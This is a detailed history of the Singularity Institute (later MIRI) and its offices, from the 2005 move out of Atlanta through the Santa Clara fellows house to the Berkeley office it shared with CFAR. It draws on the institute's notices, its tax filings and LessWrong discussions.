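# The Singularity Institute's Bay Area offices and its move to Berkeley

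## From Atlanta to Silicon Valley, 2005 to 2009: the institute's own notices

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) from its founding in 2000 until January 2013. "The Singularity" is a futurist's term for the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and technology changes in ways no one can follow. The institute began in Atlanta, moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and later housed volunteers in Santa Clara and Berkeley. By 2013 it shared a Berkeley office with the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills in workshops.

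These addresses matter because Berkeley has since become the centre of two overlapping communities. The rationalist community gathered around the blog Overcoming Bias, which Robin Hanson began in November 2006, and LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, started in February 2009. The other community works on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In *The SF Bay Area*, a wiki article on the AI Alignment Forum, Ruby lists the steps by which the region became a hub, beginning with the institute's move in February 2005. That was almost two years before Overcoming Bias and four years before LessWrong, so the institute cannot have gone west to join the rationalists.

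The San Francisco Bay Area is the ring of cities around San Francisco Bay. San Francisco is at the tip of the peninsula on the western side. Silicon Valley, the technology district, is about thirty miles to the south-east, around Palo Alto and neighbouring Stanford University, and extends through Santa Clara to San Jose. Berkeley is across the bay from San Francisco, roughly an hour's drive from Palo Alto.

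### A small charity in Atlanta

Yudkowsky had been writing about superhuman AI since the age of seventeen. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described the technologies, effort and resources needed to reach the Singularity, and proposed an institution to do the work. The institute seems to have been based in Atlanta because Yudkowsky lived there. He had moved from Chicago by June 2000, and when people on a mailing list asked how the move would affect him, he answered that Atlanta was "pretty much like Chicago" (Yudkowsky, 2000, *Re: Will Atlanta change Eliezer?*). He founded the institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) on 27 July 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the Timelines wiki.

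On its tax returns, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI with benevolent goals. In April 2001 he announced, in a notice published by the Foresight Institute as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that the new charity could take tax-deductible donations and was starting to urge other AI projects to adopt Friendly AI. That July the institute also launched Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI, and it cancelled the project in 2003.

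In the same years, Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute's focus shifted from building AI to making it safe. Its mission statement changed slowly. The first version stayed on the tax forms until 2006. The 2007 version still included developing general AI, now "safe, stable and self-modifying", and added the creation of a research community. Building an AI remained prominent until the 2013 version, which reduced it to a final clause beginning "as necessary".

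The institute had very few staff. In April 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to SL4, a mailing list he had started for futurists, that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and Michael Anissimov became advocacy director in April. The institute had little money to pay them. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), Brandon, a LessWrong member with no tie to the institute, went through its tax returns for 2002 to 2009 and put its balance at the end of 2004 at about $32,000.

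### The notice of 2005

The institute wrote on its news page, "SIAI has moved to Silicon Valley." Ruby quotes the notice from a copy archived in February 2006. The institute added that Emerson and Anissimov were both in the Bay Area, along with Yudkowsky, "since February". It said it had moved because it expected to stay in better contact with donors and to "cultivate team members and additional collaborators".

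The chronology at Timelines dates the move to 2 February 2005. The notice gives no date for the institute as a whole. Its "since February" appears in brackets after Yudkowsky's name and applies only to him. It places Emerson and Anissimov in the Bay Area without saying when they arrived or whether they had ever lived in Atlanta. The two datings are compatible. The Timelines entry shares its footnote with other items from the institute's news page, so 2 February is probably the date of an announcement, and the event behind it was probably Yudkowsky's arrival that month. Because the institute had three named staff, its founder's move can be treated as the institute's move. But 2 February should not be read as the day an office opened, because the notice doesn't mention an office.

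The stated reasons fit what the institute had recently lacked. Yudkowsky had been asking for programmers for two years, and the institute had $32,000 and needed donors. To *stay* in better contact with donors, it must already have had some, presumably including some in California, which makes it harder to credit the move with the money that came later.

### A telephone number and a post office box

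For the next few years, the institute's notices gave little detail about its location in Silicon Valley. In April 2006 the institute and Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program announced the first Singularity Summit, which became the institute's annual public conference. The release, posted by Yudkowsky (2006) in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, included a telephone number for Emerson with the area code 650, which covers Palo Alto and nearby towns. Its only street address was that of the Stanford auditorium.

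The following year, Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, described the institute as a non-profit "in Palo Alto, California" and gave its address as P.O. Box 50182, Palo Alto, with the same telephone number as before. An organisation can rent a post office box without having an office, so the address is good evidence that someone from the institute collected mail in Palo Alto in August 2007, but weak evidence of anything more.

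A lease should show up in the accounts, but Brandon's breakdown of the institute's spending in *SIAI* has no line for rent. Its categories are grants, benefits, officers' pay, contracts, travel, programmes and "other". This does not rule out a lease, since "other" included administrative and operating costs and Brandon chose not to break it down further. At most, it suggests that rent was too small to stand out to someone reading the returns for this kind of expense.

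No record of an institute office in San Francisco has turned up, though two of the institute's connections to the city could be mistaken for evidence of one. The 2007 Summit was held there, at the Palace of Fine Arts, as were the Summits of 2010 and 2012, and Clarium Capital, the hedge fund of the institute's most important donor, was based in the city. Summit venues are a poor guide to where the institute had its offices. The first Summit was at Stanford, and *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* (Fox, 2008), sent to the same mailing list, advertised the third at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, the conference then began alternating between the Bay Area and New York, where the institute had no base.

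### Was the region worth its price?

The Bay Area is one of the most expensive places in the world to live, and from 2011 LessWrong members argued over whether a small charity should be based there. Brandon thought well of the institute after reading its tax returns and decided to donate, but the first suggestion in *SIAI* was that the institute consider "relocating to a cheaper part of the planet", because researchers would have to accept less than the market rate and their pay would go further there.

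The filings list Yudkowsky's 2009 pay as $95,000. He explained in the comments that the payroll company had mistakenly counted a month of 2010 pay in 2009, which puts a normal year nearer $88,000. Michael Vassar, president of the institute from early 2009, received about $52,000. One commenter thought that was too little for San Francisco or New York, and another passed on advice from programmer friends who had moved to San Francisco that any job there paying under $90,000 would feel like subsistence.

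Someone else proposed splitting the organisation, with a full-time networker in the Bay Area and the theorists somewhere cheap. The objection was that colleagues work better face to face than by e-mail, which supports keeping everyone in one place, though that place need not be California.

A sharper exchange followed on LessWrong around 2012. The critic saw no compelling reason for the institute to be in Silicon Valley, since it produced philosophical essays and an annual conference, wrote no software, did no direct research in computer science, and employed few computer scientists. The critic added that most of its money came from a handful of large donors, who would presumably keep giving wherever it was. The defender replied that no other place had so many people interested in these subjects, whether as donors, critics or possible employees, and that donors to every charity like to meet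 the people they fund. The defender's main comparison was the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. It had moved from St Petersburg, Florida, to San Francisco for the same reasons, and began receiving multi-million-dollar gifts within a year or two.

Wikimedia is a poor precedent because Wikipedia was becoming one of the most visited websites in the world in those years, and it might well have attracted large gifts even in Florida. The critic's counterexample, that Facebook stayed in Massachusetts until 2011, was worse, because the company had moved to Palo Alto in 2004.

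The critic had the stronger argument about recruitment, at least for this period, and the best evidence comes from the institute itself. Its account of 2009, which Timelines quotes, called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". Many participants in its new Visiting Fellows program, which gave volunteers room and board while they worked on its projects, had first come across the institute through the site. The institute did not need a Californian address to recruit people online. The recruits did need somewhere to go afterwards, but a house in a cheaper city would have been enough.

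Donations were large compared with what the institute could have saved in a cheaper city. If a cheaper city had cut three salaries the size of Yudkowsky's by a third, the institute would have saved about $88,000 a year. In 2007 Peter Thiel, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra together gave it $323,000. Living in Silicon Valley paid for itself if it brought in even one regular donor on that scale, so the argument depends on whether it did.

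### Thiel and the order of events

The donor in question was Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and president of Clarium. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 he matched other people's gifts to the institute up to $100,000, and the drive reached that limit. That was about three times the institute's total holdings a year earlier. Thiel joined its board of advisors on 13 February 2006 and, according to Timelines, continued to fund it until 2015, later through the Thiel Foundation. The defender on LessWrong suspected that none of this would have happened if the institute had stayed in Atlanta. The critic pointed out that Thiel could use the internet and afford a plane ticket.

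The money came ten months after the move, but the move may not have been the cause. The institute had hired Emerson, its first executive director, eleven months before it moved. Finding donors is a large part of that job, and he might have found Thiel from Georgia. Yudkowsky also had ties to Palo Alto before 2005. The tax-exemption notice of 2001 describes him as a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank based there, whose co-founders both spoke alongside Thiel at the first Summit. Thiel also gave to work outside the Bay Area. In September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million, far more than the institute had received, to the anti-ageing work of the Methuselah Foundation, whose best-known scientist, Aubrey de Grey, lived in Cambridge, England.

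The institute's balance rose from about $32,000 to $165,000 by the end of 2005, or to $95,000 according to the opening figure on the next return, which does not match. The matching drive overlapped with only the last twelve days of the year, so the institute was probably raising more in its first Californian year even before Thiel's offer. The returns do not show whether the increase was due to the move to California or to Emerson.

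Distance probably mattered more to Thiel's later involvement than to the first gift. Within five months of the offer, Thiel was moderating the Summit at Stanford with Emerson, and Clarium was among its sponsors. The next year Thiel was master of ceremonies in San Francisco. Such involvement is much easier to keep up with people who live half an hour away. To judge whether distance mattered to the first gift, we still need a dated account of how Thiel and the institute met. If they met at a local event after February 2005, the defender's suspicion looks plausible. If they already knew each other, the move may have been partly a result of the friendship.

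### Where the staff worked

Notices and letterheads give dates and an organisation's stated motives, but they rarely show where people worked. Between 2005 and 2009 the institute's staff may have worked at home. The one hint that they worked elsewhere is a police item dated 10 December 2009, about an internal theft that the institute had discovered in November and later put at $118,803. The item placed the institute in the 1400 block of Adams Drive but named no town. Menlo Park, next to Palo Alto, has an Adams Drive, where the Menlo Park Police Department's *Police Daily Log for January 29, 2026* (2026) records an arrest. The institute may have rented rooms there, though the address could as easily have been a bookkeeper's. By then its volunteers had a house in Santa Clara, which we know about from people who stayed there or tried to find it, such as the visitor who asked *Where in the world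 is the SIAI house?*

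## The Santa Clara house and the Berkeley apartments, 2009 to 2011: participants' accounts

In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers lived and worked in a large house in Santa Clara as the institute's guests. The address was 3755 Benton Street by 2010, and probably from the start. The guests had whiteboards and a set of projects on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, had launched the Visiting Fellows program with Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009), she wrote that working with the guests "felt like I was learning to think".

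Two of the fifteen described their stay in comments on the LessWrong copy of her notice, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. One, a software developer from Sweden, had worried about not being talented enough but spent five weeks of holiday there. The developer worked on the Singularity Summit's website, on a web tool that combined people's guesses about separate events into an overall forecast, and on papers with Shulman and Nick Tarleton. There were also games, trips to San Francisco and long arguments about decision theory. The other found talking with people immersed in these ideas far more instructive and motivating than following them online, and recommended the library. A housemate had catalogued the library and the Wii games, listing the library by location, including the living-room floor.

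Both commenters had come back. The developer was posting from the house and seemed to have found a programming job in the Bay Area, partly to earn money to donate and partly to stay close to the projects. The other was back as a volunteer, writing academic papers. Their praise appeared under a recruitment notice, where people who had gone home disappointed had little reason to post. Their comments are still good evidence that a summer in the house could lead someone to move across the world.

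Brandon lists the institute's achievements in *SIAI*. They include two papers on machine ethics that Shulman wrote for a conference that October, one with Tarleton and one with Henrik Jonsson, and a paper on expected utility by Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow.

### Room, board and airfare

With the December call, the institute began taking fellows all year round, and people could apply at any time by e-mailing about their interests and skills. The institute covered room and board, and airfare if necessary, but paid no stipend. Salamon's sample projects included research on decision theory, improving the LessWrong wiki, planning a popular book and making videos about AI risk. She wanted capable people who cared about existential risk, and she gave extra credit for management experience, legal training, extraversion or being unlike the typical LessWrong reader. She urged people who were hesitant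 to apply anyway, because she considered missing a good candidate much worse than reading an extra application.

The institute had partly caused that hesitation. Around 2002 Yudkowsky had written a guide for would-be programmers, and several commenters, one of whom had just applied, said it had made them think the institute had no use for anyone but geniuses and donors. Yudkowsky admitted that the guide needed updating and wrote that Salamon and others in Vassar's circle were "more effective cooperators than I am". Because the program could use people such as editors and event organisers, it had many more candidates to choose from than his earlier search for programmers.

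Nineteen people had e-mailed by the time Salamon posted a count in the comments. Some waited a long time for an answer, including one who had written on 10 January and was still asking about it. Jasen Murray later took over running the program, and the LessWrong copy of the call now gives his address where the original gave Salamon's.

In May 2010 the institute made its last call for that summer's fellows, who could stay for anything from a week to three months and would help with the Summit in San Francisco in August. It now asked for people who were "skilled at creating community" as well as for mathematicians and researchers. One fellow who spent a month there around the time of the Summit taught someone to program in C, proofread, helped with a grant application and drafted a paper on AI. This fellow's published account made no serious complaint about the institute.

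In February 2011 Murray told Holden Karnofsky (2011), a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the program cost about $15,000 a month. That is about $180,000 a year, more than a third of the institute's total spending of about $500,000. Murray, de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk received $1,500 a month plus room and board, and the others received only room and board. Murray said the program had "almost paid for itself" in donations, but he was judging his own program and gave no figures. Louie Helm, who became the institute's director of development later that year, complained that Karnofsky had interviewed someone who did not know the organisation's plans or finances. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had put him in touch with Murray, and that Vassar and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, had both sent corrections to the notes.

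### The move to Berkeley

On 9 November 2010 Murray, posting as Jasen (2010), announced in *Bye Bye Benton* that the program was moving to a "larger and more permanent location in Berkeley". He wrote that nothing was final, but that November would be the last month at Benton Street regardless. He invited LessWrong readers to a farewell party on the 13th. Two of the four people who replied wanted lifts, one from San Francisco and the other from Berkeley. Another asked which part of Berkeley the program was moving to and got no answer.

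The permanent location took longer than Murray had hoped. Someone planning to visit on 9 January 2011 asked *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* and learned that the program was in temporary quarters. In 2011 the institute's offices were reportedly four apartments in downtown Berkeley, which were probably the temporary quarters if the institute already had them in January. In February it was still "thinking about upgrading our living/working facilities", according to Karnofsky's notes, which suggests that the fellows still lived where they worked, as they had in Santa Clara.

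Murray wrote that the new place would be larger and more permanent, which may explain why the program left Benton Street, but he did not say why it was moving to Berkeley. No one else on the staff is known to have explained the choice. When the institute took a new office in central Berkeley in 2013, MIRI (2013) praised its closeness to a station on BART, the regional rail network, and to the mathematicians at the University of California. Those reasons are weak evidence of why the institute first came to the city, because by then it had been there for more than two years and was moving from one Berkeley office to another.

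### The camps of 2011

The fellowship in its existing form ended in March 2011. Murray proposed replacing it with a *Rationality Boot Camp*, ten weeks of training from June to mid-August with room, board and airfare paid. Participants would get up together six days a week, meditate, exercise, attend classes and learn to draw. They would also practise "rejection therapy", making requests that people would probably refuse. Murray promised to test exercises against each other and track the results. One reader pointed out that US Army basic training also lasted ten weeks and that keeping army hours would mean 660 hours of instruction, and suggested trying a single week first.

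The place the institute had rented for its boot camp came with a free week at the beginning, and Salamon used it for a *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June. She taught it with Divia Melwani and Luke Muehlhauser, a newcomer from Los Angeles. The institute offered beds in shared rooms in a rented house, and participants paid only for their travel. It received 112 applications for just over 20 places. One boot camp applicant who had heard nothing back said it had taken months and some pestering to learn the result of an earlier fellowship application. Salamon apologised for not having kept the fellowship applicants informed.

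A participant in the longer camp kept a public diary, *The first four days* (2011). Unlike most accounts of the institute's shared houses, it was written before the author knew how things would turn out. The author shared a house with ten others and spent part of the second day on the streets of Berkeley, offering to swap T-shirts with strangers and asking for free ice cream in at least three shops. Others asked passers-by for money, which the author disliked. A session on "non-violent communication", a method of resolving conflicts, set off the author's "woo detector". In a game about revising estimates after hearing other people's reasons, nobody kept proper records, although the camp had promised to measure its results.

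Less than a week into the camp, the diarist expected to enjoy the summer and benefit from living with bright housemates, but doubted that the lessons would help much. Salamon replied that the institute was running the camp "mostly to learn how to run such programs". The institute kept developing the curriculum, and in 2012 it spun off the training work as the Center for Applied Rationality.

### From visiting fellow to executive director

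Muehlhauser's is the best-documented case of a visitor joining the staff. While living in Los Angeles, he assumed he was not special enough even for an unpaid fellowship. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he said that Helm had to call him on Skype and talk him into making contact. He moved to the Bay Area in April 2011 and worked without pay for a few months. One of his first projects was the institute's first strategic plan, on which he spent over a hundred hours working with everyone in the organisation. The institute hired him as a researcher at the end of the summer, and by November, less than nine months after first contact, he was its executive director.

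An unpaid stay let the institute watch someone work before offering a salary, and let the newcomer get to know everyone who would have a say in the decision. The strategic plan suited both purposes well. Shulman and Helm, whom the institute hired at the same time as Muehlhauser, had also volunteered first.

Being near his colleagues also seems to have changed his mind about academic publishing. In March 2011, while still in Los Angeles, he argued on LessWrong that the institute should publish in mainstream academic journals. After he arrived, he wrote a second post arguing that it should not, because journals were slow and the time was better spent on new ideas. He may have learned things that outsiders could not see, or he may have picked up his colleagues' opinions. Shared offices and houses encourage both, and it is unclear from his account which happened.

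It is less clear how much of this was due to shared living. Muehlhauser called himself a former visiting fellow, but he arrived after the regular program had ended and before the camps began, and he did not say where he slept. His story is better evidence for the role of unpaid trial work in the same city as the staff. There were also vacancies to fill, because Vassar had decided to give up his salary and start a personalised medicine company, and Murray resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity. When a LessWrong member asked whether promoting a recent intern so quickly would look bad, Muehlhauser answered that the institute was not a place where you had to "pay your dues". He also used the video to recruit. Like Salamon in 2009, he urged viewers to apply rather than rule themselves out.

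### Did the program create the local community?

MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) makes the largest claim for the program, crediting it in a letter of thanks to Vassar with having "essentially created" the in-person LessWrong community in the Bay Area. Letters of thanks don't usually apportion credit carefully. The newsletter also went out under the name of Muehlhauser, who had come up through the program and now ran the organisation he was praising.

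Readers of Overcoming Bias were meeting in the Bay Area before the Santa Clara house existed. On 21 February 2008 they met for dinner at a Sichuan restaurant in Millbrae, south of San Francisco. Fifteen people had said they would definitely come, and another 27 had said maybe. That November a reader named Robin Gane-McCalla started regular meetings at TechShop, a workshop space in Menlo Park. Yudkowsky (2008) announced the second one in *Bay Area Meetup Wed 12/10 @8pm*, and by then the group had its own page on Meetup. This was about six months before the first fellows arrived. The meetings were not wholly independent of the institute, since Yudkowsky advertised them, but the blog's readers could clearly organise themselves without a house full of fellows.

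The fellowship brought in people who lived too far away to attend a monthly meeting, and some of them settled in the area. They included the Swedish developer, Muehlhauser and another former fellow who mentioned living in the Bay Area when defending the boot camp in 2011. The program also gave local readers somewhere to meet. *Jul 12 Bay Area meetup*, the notice for a gathering in Santa Clara in July 2009, advertised a larger house than usual and the chance to meet Vassar, Robin Hanson and the institute's summer interns. In September 2010 LessWrong readers celebrated Yudkowsky's birthday at Benton Street. "Essentially created" is a fair description of the part of the community that had moved there to live and work together, but it is too strong for the group that was already meeting every month.

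It is hard to say how large that part was, because the accounts come from the people who stayed. The institute did not publish how many fellows came or how many settled. One reader anticipated this problem and asked everyone who attended the boot camp to write about it, because people who have put effort into something that failed them are tempted to keep quiet.

Vassar's earlier work in New York suggests that a community could form without the institute's housing. According to MIRI, he began building a group there in 2006 and 2007, and by 2013 it was the largest outside the Bay Area, though it had no institute office to gather around. Shulman, Willey and Murray, who later helped run the program in California, all came from that group.

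Some of the Bay Area's social events still took place in Silicon Valley after the program moved to Berkeley. On 26 February 2011, three months after the fellows left Santa Clara, Murray invited LessWrong readers to a party at Tortuga, a planned community that Patri Friedman had founded in Mountain View.

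## The Berkeley office shared with CFAR, 2012 to 2013: newsletters and filings

In August 2011, after that year's camps, the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) proposed to "spin off rationality training to another organization" and concentrate on Friendly AI research. The institute still called the rationality community a critical source of funding and talent, and wanted "a larger community of critical thinkers for use in recruiting" and fundraising. A LessWrong member who welcomed the split pointed out that the institute's donors expected to pay for AI work, while many people who might value lessons in reasoning thought a Singularity unlikely.

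The new organisation's articles of incorporation date from 18 July 2011 and give its name as the Feynman Foundation, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. People at the institute called it "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" until May 2012, when they announced the final name, Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012). The user beoShaffer had suggested the name, according to the LessWrong post *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. CFAR counts 2012 as its founding year and names Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as its founders, in a statement quoted in EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*.

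Sources differ on when CFAR became a tax-exempt charity. Timelines gives 26 July 2011, eight days after the articles of incorporation, which is implausibly quick. In its July 2012 newsletter, MIRI (2012) wrote that CFAR had "recently" received the status. The tax authorities often backdate an exemption to the day of incorporation, so both dates may be right.

In that newsletter the institute still expected to spin CFAR off "later this year". By December it was calling CFAR "now-separate", and in January 2013 MIRI told donors that CFAR ran entirely on its own funding. Salamon had left the institute's staff to become CFAR's executive director. The institute had also sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, and it renamed itself MIRI that January to avoid confusion with the buyer.

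The accounts suggest that the two organisations' finances separated around the start of 2013. The Center for Applied Rationality's *Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013 reports that CFAR spent only $3,219 in 2012, none of it on salaries. Yet CFAR had run three short camps that summer, and a maths camp for high school students, so someone else, almost certainly the institute, must have paid for most of this. In 2013 CFAR spent $644,478 and had nine employees. The institute's spending meanwhile fell from $1,314,099 to $702,093, according to Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a web page that reproduces the institute's tax return for 2014. The two organisations' combined spending hardly changed, at about $1.32 million in 2012 and $1.35 million in 2013. But only part of the fall in the institute's spending can be due to CFAR taking on its own costs,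 because the institute had also stopped paying for the Summit.

The institute and CFAR remained close. Jesse Liptrap, a bioinformatician at the University of California, Berkeley, was the institute's treasurer in July 2012 and CFAR's treasurer in 2013. CFAR's secretary, Michael Blume, had helped to fund the institute's matching drive in the winter of 2012. CFAR answered "No" to the question on its tax form about whether it was related to another organisation, but that question is about control, which one shared officer would not establish. In the summer of 2013 MIRI was still calling CFAR its "child organization".

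### One small office or two

The institute worked from four apartments in downtown Berkeley in 2011 and rented a new office in the city during 2012. It told donors about the office in its January 2013 newsletter, but didn't give the address or the month it was rented. Earlier newsletters narrow the date a little. In July 2012 the institute was inviting interns to work in Berkeley, and MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that Alex Altair, a new researcher, was based at "our Berkeley headquarters".

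That November, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barász held a week-long mathematics workshop there on how a system can reason about its own probabilistic beliefs. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute mainly wanted to find out how large such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable, and was surprised when the team produced a significant result. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) explained that a careful formal treatment of probabilistic logic can avoid many classical paradoxes of self-reference. The newsletters disagree on whether the workshop ended on the 17th or the 18th, but the December one places it at the "headquarters in Berkeley", seven months before the institute moved to the address it kept for several years.

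When MIRI announced that later move, it wrote that it and CFAR had spent "the past several months" in a "much-too-small office on the outskirts of Berkeley". This was probably the office rented in 2012. The institute is not known to have moved in the first half of 2013, and in January it had described its new office as bustling every day, which is consistent with a place that would soon be too small. However, "several months" is an odd description of a lease that had begun before September. The phrase fits better if the September headquarters was still one of the apartments and the lease started late in the autumn. The institute kept 2721 Shattuck Avenue #1023 as an alternative postal address after the move, but that looks like a rented mailbox and does not help to locate the old office.

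CFAR was probably the reason for the crowding, since it was hiring while the institute was losing people. According to Timelines, Amy Willey left the institute around the end of 2012, Michael Anissimov in January 2013 and Ioven Fables, who worked on operations, in April. CFAR had paid no salaries in 2012 but paid nine employees over the course of 2013. They may never all have needed a desk at once, but they would still have filled a small office quickly.

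### 2030 Addison Street

At the end of June 2013, the institute and CFAR took over the third floor of 2030 Addison Street. MIRI gave most of the credit to Louie Helm, by then its deputy director. The building was half a block from an exit of the Downtown Berkeley station and two blocks from the university campus. MIRI expected the location to make it easier to meet professors and students, and noted that the university ranked fifth in the world in mathematics and first in mathematical logic.

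It also listed three advantages of sharing with CFAR: each organisation could expand into the other's rooms for short periods, they could share printers and other equipment, and their communities would benefit from contact with each other.

The flexibility of having spare rooms probably helped the institute more than CFAR. The institute had an immediate use for them, since it ran a third research workshop from 8 to 14 July, about a week after the move, and a fourth in September. It gave a week-long workshop as its example when explaining the first advantage. CFAR needed the rooms less because participants and instructors stayed on site at its seven four-day workshops in 2013, and it taught that year's maths camp on the university campus. It acquired a permanent workshop venue in 2018.

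CFAR may have gained more from low rent, which MIRI did not mention. CFAR's 2013 return lists $11,136 for premises, less than 2% of its spending. The institute, with eight employees, paid $70,723 for premises in 2014. The years differ, and CFAR was at Addison Street for only half of 2013. But even if all of the $11,136 was for July to December, its rent there would have been about $22,000 a year, less than a third of the institute's bill. Either CFAR had much less space or the institute was paying part of its rent. The institute did give CFAR a $20,000 grant in 2014. CFAR had ended 2013 with net assets of $3,727 and a loan of $30,000, so low rent would have mattered to it much more than a shared printer. The institute's rent for 2012 and 2013 has not been found, so it is unknown how much more it paid at Addison Street than at its previous office.

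### The university two blocks away

It is hard to find a researcher who joined the institute because it moved closer to the campus. Christiano took his doctorate at Berkeley, but he was already one of the institute's research associates in April 2012. Of the others at the November workshop, Herreshoff had a Stanford degree and had worked with the institute on and off since 2007, and Barász was at Google. That December, the institute also announced Benja Fallenstein, a student in Vienna, and Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist in Wisconsin, as research associates.

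In 2014, its first full year at Addison Street, the institute hosted eight visiting researchers, hired two research fellows and released 14 technical papers and reports. In its account of the year, reproduced by Siviq, the institute mentioned no one from the university. It reported launching MIRIx, a programme of more than ten groups that introduced dozens of potential researchers to its work. Because people can take part in such groups from anywhere, the programme is a poor reason to rent offices beside a mathematics department.

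Liptrap worked at the university, but he had found the institute's circle through a LessWrong meetup in the spring of 2009, when the institute was still in Silicon Valley. The first maths camp, held on the Berkeley campus in August 2012, also came before the move. Professors may have come to lunch or an evening talk at Addison Street without being mentioned in a newsletter or tax return. The lack of any mention is stronger evidence about hiring, since the institute liked to announce new researchers. The institute also asked people to contact it before visiting because its staff kept irregular hours, and that can't have helped it meet students.

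### How long they shared

CFAR gave its address as suite 310 on its 2013 return. By October 2015, when the institute filed its return for 2014, it had moved its main address to the seventh floor of the same building, though it still kept its books in suite 300. It may have kept its third-floor space and added the seventh floor. If it did leave the third floor, it shared that floor with CFAR for a little over two years at most.

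They went on sharing premises, or at least a landlord. In a later LessWrong exchange, someone complained that the landlord of the "MIRI/CFAR space" refused every improvement, even when the tenants offered to pay for it. Someone else replied that this was unacceptable and that there was a plan to move, but that property in Berkeley was difficult. A third person believed that the institute, at least, would be moving out. The institute was still on the seventh floor in November 2016, according to Siviq, and had moved to 2036 Bancroft Way, also in Berkeley, by November 2019, according to Siviq's copy of its 2018 return. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the return for 2024, gives its address as a private mailbox on Market Street in San Francisco. Like the post office box in Palo Alto twenty years earlier, the mailbox is poor evidence of where anyone works, and the telephone number still has the area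 code for Berkeley and Oakland.

The institute was already in Berkeley by 2011 and rented an office there during 2012. In 2013 it took a new name and moved to Addison Street, which became its long-term address.

### The dispute over CFAR's purpose

MIRI had listed contact between the two communities as a benefit. Three years later, some of CFAR's supporters thought the two had grown too close. On 3 December 2016, Salamon announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would concentrate on AI safety, and compared the change to Muehlhauser's reorganisation of the institute. CFAR had not mentioned AI when it described its mission to the tax authorities in 2013. It had said it would develop tools for clear thinking and teach them to people likely to use them for philanthropic ends.

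Several LessWrong members objected, and at least two said they would stop donating. One argued that an organisation protects the methods it teaches by not favouring a cause. If CFAR's staff made AI risk their official priority, worked mostly with people who agreed, and socialised with rationalists who also agreed, this member said, they would be tempted to find and teach only the kinds of reasoning that supported it. Another suggested two organisations, as when Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, separated from GiveWell. A lawyer who had attended one of the 2011 camps thought training AI researchers and teaching people to reason well were both worthwhile but interfered with each other.

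Supporters replied that little had changed, since CFAR had always looked for capable, altruistic and rational people and hoped that they would improve one another. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon answered with the slogan "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". A Brier score measures the accuracy of someone's probability estimates, so she was promising to improve people's judgement rather than to spread a message. The argument continued on the discussion site Arbital, where Zolayvar's (2016) *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* invited comments on the change. Salamon replied there that she wanted CFAR to pursue rationality "for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and admitted that she had not worked out how to say it clearly. The new wording did not settle the objectors' question of which aim would take priority if honest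 reasoning led someone away from AI safety.

The shared office probably did not cause the change. Salamon had worked at the institute since 2008. According to a New York Times article quoted by Timelines, she volunteered in 2011 to address people's difficulty in thinking clearly about AI risk. One of that year's camps had "existential risk" in its title. In April 2012 the institute described the planned maths camp as a step towards finding young mathematicians for its own research. All of this came before the shared office on Addison Street. Salamon, a founder, had wanted the same thing from the start, which is enough to explain the 2016 decision.

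Working side by side may still have made it easier to act on that aim. In July 2015 CFAR ran a three-week fellows programme for the institute, and Open Philanthropy understood that it had been relatively successful at recruiting staff for the institute. From 2018 the two organisations ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. Sharing an office may also have made it harder for CFAR's staff to disagree, which would fit the first objector's argument, but the known objections came from donors and former participants. Galef, CFAR's president, stepped down at the end of 2016 to work on a spin-off that Salamon said would "not have opinions on AI". It is not clear whether she left the post because of the new focus.

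## How Berkeley became the centre: surveys, personal accounts and the debate about leaving

By June 2017, 894 people had been through CFAR's programmes. In a report on its alumni, CFAR (2017) separated those whose expected impact on the world it had increased from the other alumni who answered its survey. In the first group, 29% said they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% in the second.

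### What the CFAR figures show

The first group had 159 people. CFAR's staff read the survey answers and counted someone if they judged that the person was now on a high-impact path, that this path was substantially better than the old one, and that CFAR had played a significant role in the change. They added a few more people after talking to them.

CFAR did not give the size of the second group, but roughly half the alumni answered the survey, and subtracting the 159 in the first group leaves about 290 people. That would mean about 46 people in the first group and 20 in the second had moved because of CFAR, or around 65 in its first five years. This total is more useful for the history of Berkeley than the gap between the percentages, because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of impact.

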